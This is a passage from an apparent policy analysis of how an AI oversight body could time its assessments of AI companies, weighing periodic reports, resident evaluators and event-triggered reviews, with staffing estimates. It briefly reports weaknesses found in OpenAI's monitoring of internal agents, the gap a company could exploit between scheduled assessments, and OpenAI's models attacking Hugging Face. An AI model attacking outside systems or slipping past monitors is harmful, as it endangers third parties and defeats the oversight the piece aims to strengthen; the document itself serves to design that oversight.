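But periodic assessment doesn't solve the shortage of hard tests. The second exercise partly avoided this problem by using the company's own data, but Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated too.

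Periodic company assessments are also weaker against misuse, because most criminals can use a model only once it is on sale, whereas a company's own agents may be dangerous long before release. An oversight body that no longer tested each model at release would need another way to check the safeguards on models sold to customers. Short, reusable tests might be enough for many models, with a longer review if the results looked unusual.

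### Choosing the interval

The table assumes that each of five companies releases a model every 38 days, as Anthropic recently has, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months. It also assumes that each assessment takes as much work as METR's second exercise, and that the public learns about an event after, on average, half the interval between assessments plus two months for evaluators to write their report.

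| Time between reports | Releases by one company | Releases by five companies | Capability doublings | Average wait for news of an event | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 | 12 | 0.75 | 3.5 months | 11 |
| 6 months | 4.8 | 24 | 1.5 | 5 months | 5 |
| 12 months | 9.6 | 48 | 3 | 8 months | 3 |

The length of task that models can complete grows eightfold over three doublings, so an annual report may describe a company whose newest models are very different by the next report. Annual audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, suit matters that change slowly, such as who inside a company can overrule its safety staff.

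The two-month figure comes from METR's first exercise, which ended 64 days before METR published its report. METR published its report on the second exercise on 5 November, only a week after that exercise ended. By then, the newest evidence in the first report was 234 days old, which is almost two doublings at a rate of one every four months. Anthropic had released at least four models since the first report appeared. The second exercise did not update METR's evidence on Google and Meta.

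Evaluators can still learn what happened between reports by studying logs, interviewing staff and reconstructing an incident from five months earlier, provided that the company kept good records. But they can't prevent harm that has already happened. METR's finding about the 15 July models became public 113 days later, after Anthropic had released three more.

A company that knows the dates could also behave better while the evaluators are present, and wait until they leave to relax its monitoring or give agents wider permissions. If an assessment takes four weeks out of every 26, the company has the other 22 weeks to do this. The oversight body could choose some dates at random and require the company to record every change to its safeguards.

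Reporting every six months is a reasonable starting point if capability doubles every four months, since a fairly small team could assess five companies at that pace. But METR's findings suggest that this may be too slow. If task lengths are now doubling every two months, in line with the faster progress METR estimated at Anthropic, there would be three doublings between reports. To keep that to 1.5, the body would have to report every three months and would need twice as many people.

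Faster progress would still add to the body's work, even though more frequent releases would not, because the body would need to assess companies more often. If it kept the same interval to save staff, larger changes would go unexamined between assessments.

### Continuous presence and reviews after an event

Resident evaluators can investigate a change without waiting for the next assessment. This would have been useful after METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the fixes. A resident evaluator might be able to check such fixes within days.

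Resident evaluators may know about a problem long before the public does, though, especially if the company can redact their findings. They also cost more. If every company had a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, five companies would need 30 evaluators, almost twice as many as the larger estimate for six-monthly assessments. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Without good tests, even a large resident team might be unable to judge what it sees.

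The alternative is to begin a review in response to an event, such as a serious incident, a large jump in capability or a decision to weaken a safeguard. METR began such a review after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and published its investigation on 26 August. Cotra says that METR could not share everything, but that a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the investigators.

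Event-triggered reviews use people where they are most needed, but someone has to recognise the event. Anthropic did not consider its early warning threshold crossed in July, while METR thought it plausible that it had been. If a review could begin only when the company declared the threshold crossed, nobody would have started one. The oversight body could set its own trigger lower, for example when the company's estimate of AI's effect on its research reached 1.5 instead of 2. It would then conduct some unnecessary reviews but be less likely to miss a necessary one because of a small error.

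An oversight body could combine these methods without putting a large team in every company. Ten residents, two at each of five companies, could watch for triggers and check urgent fixes. Separate staff would write the six-monthly reports, so the people judging a company would not work in its offices. This would take five to 16 people, depending on how thorough the assessments were. One extra review per company per year, at 12 person-weeks each, would take about one more person. The total would be roughly 16 to 27 evaluators, fewer than the 38 people in the EU AI Office's safety team, though that team already has other work.
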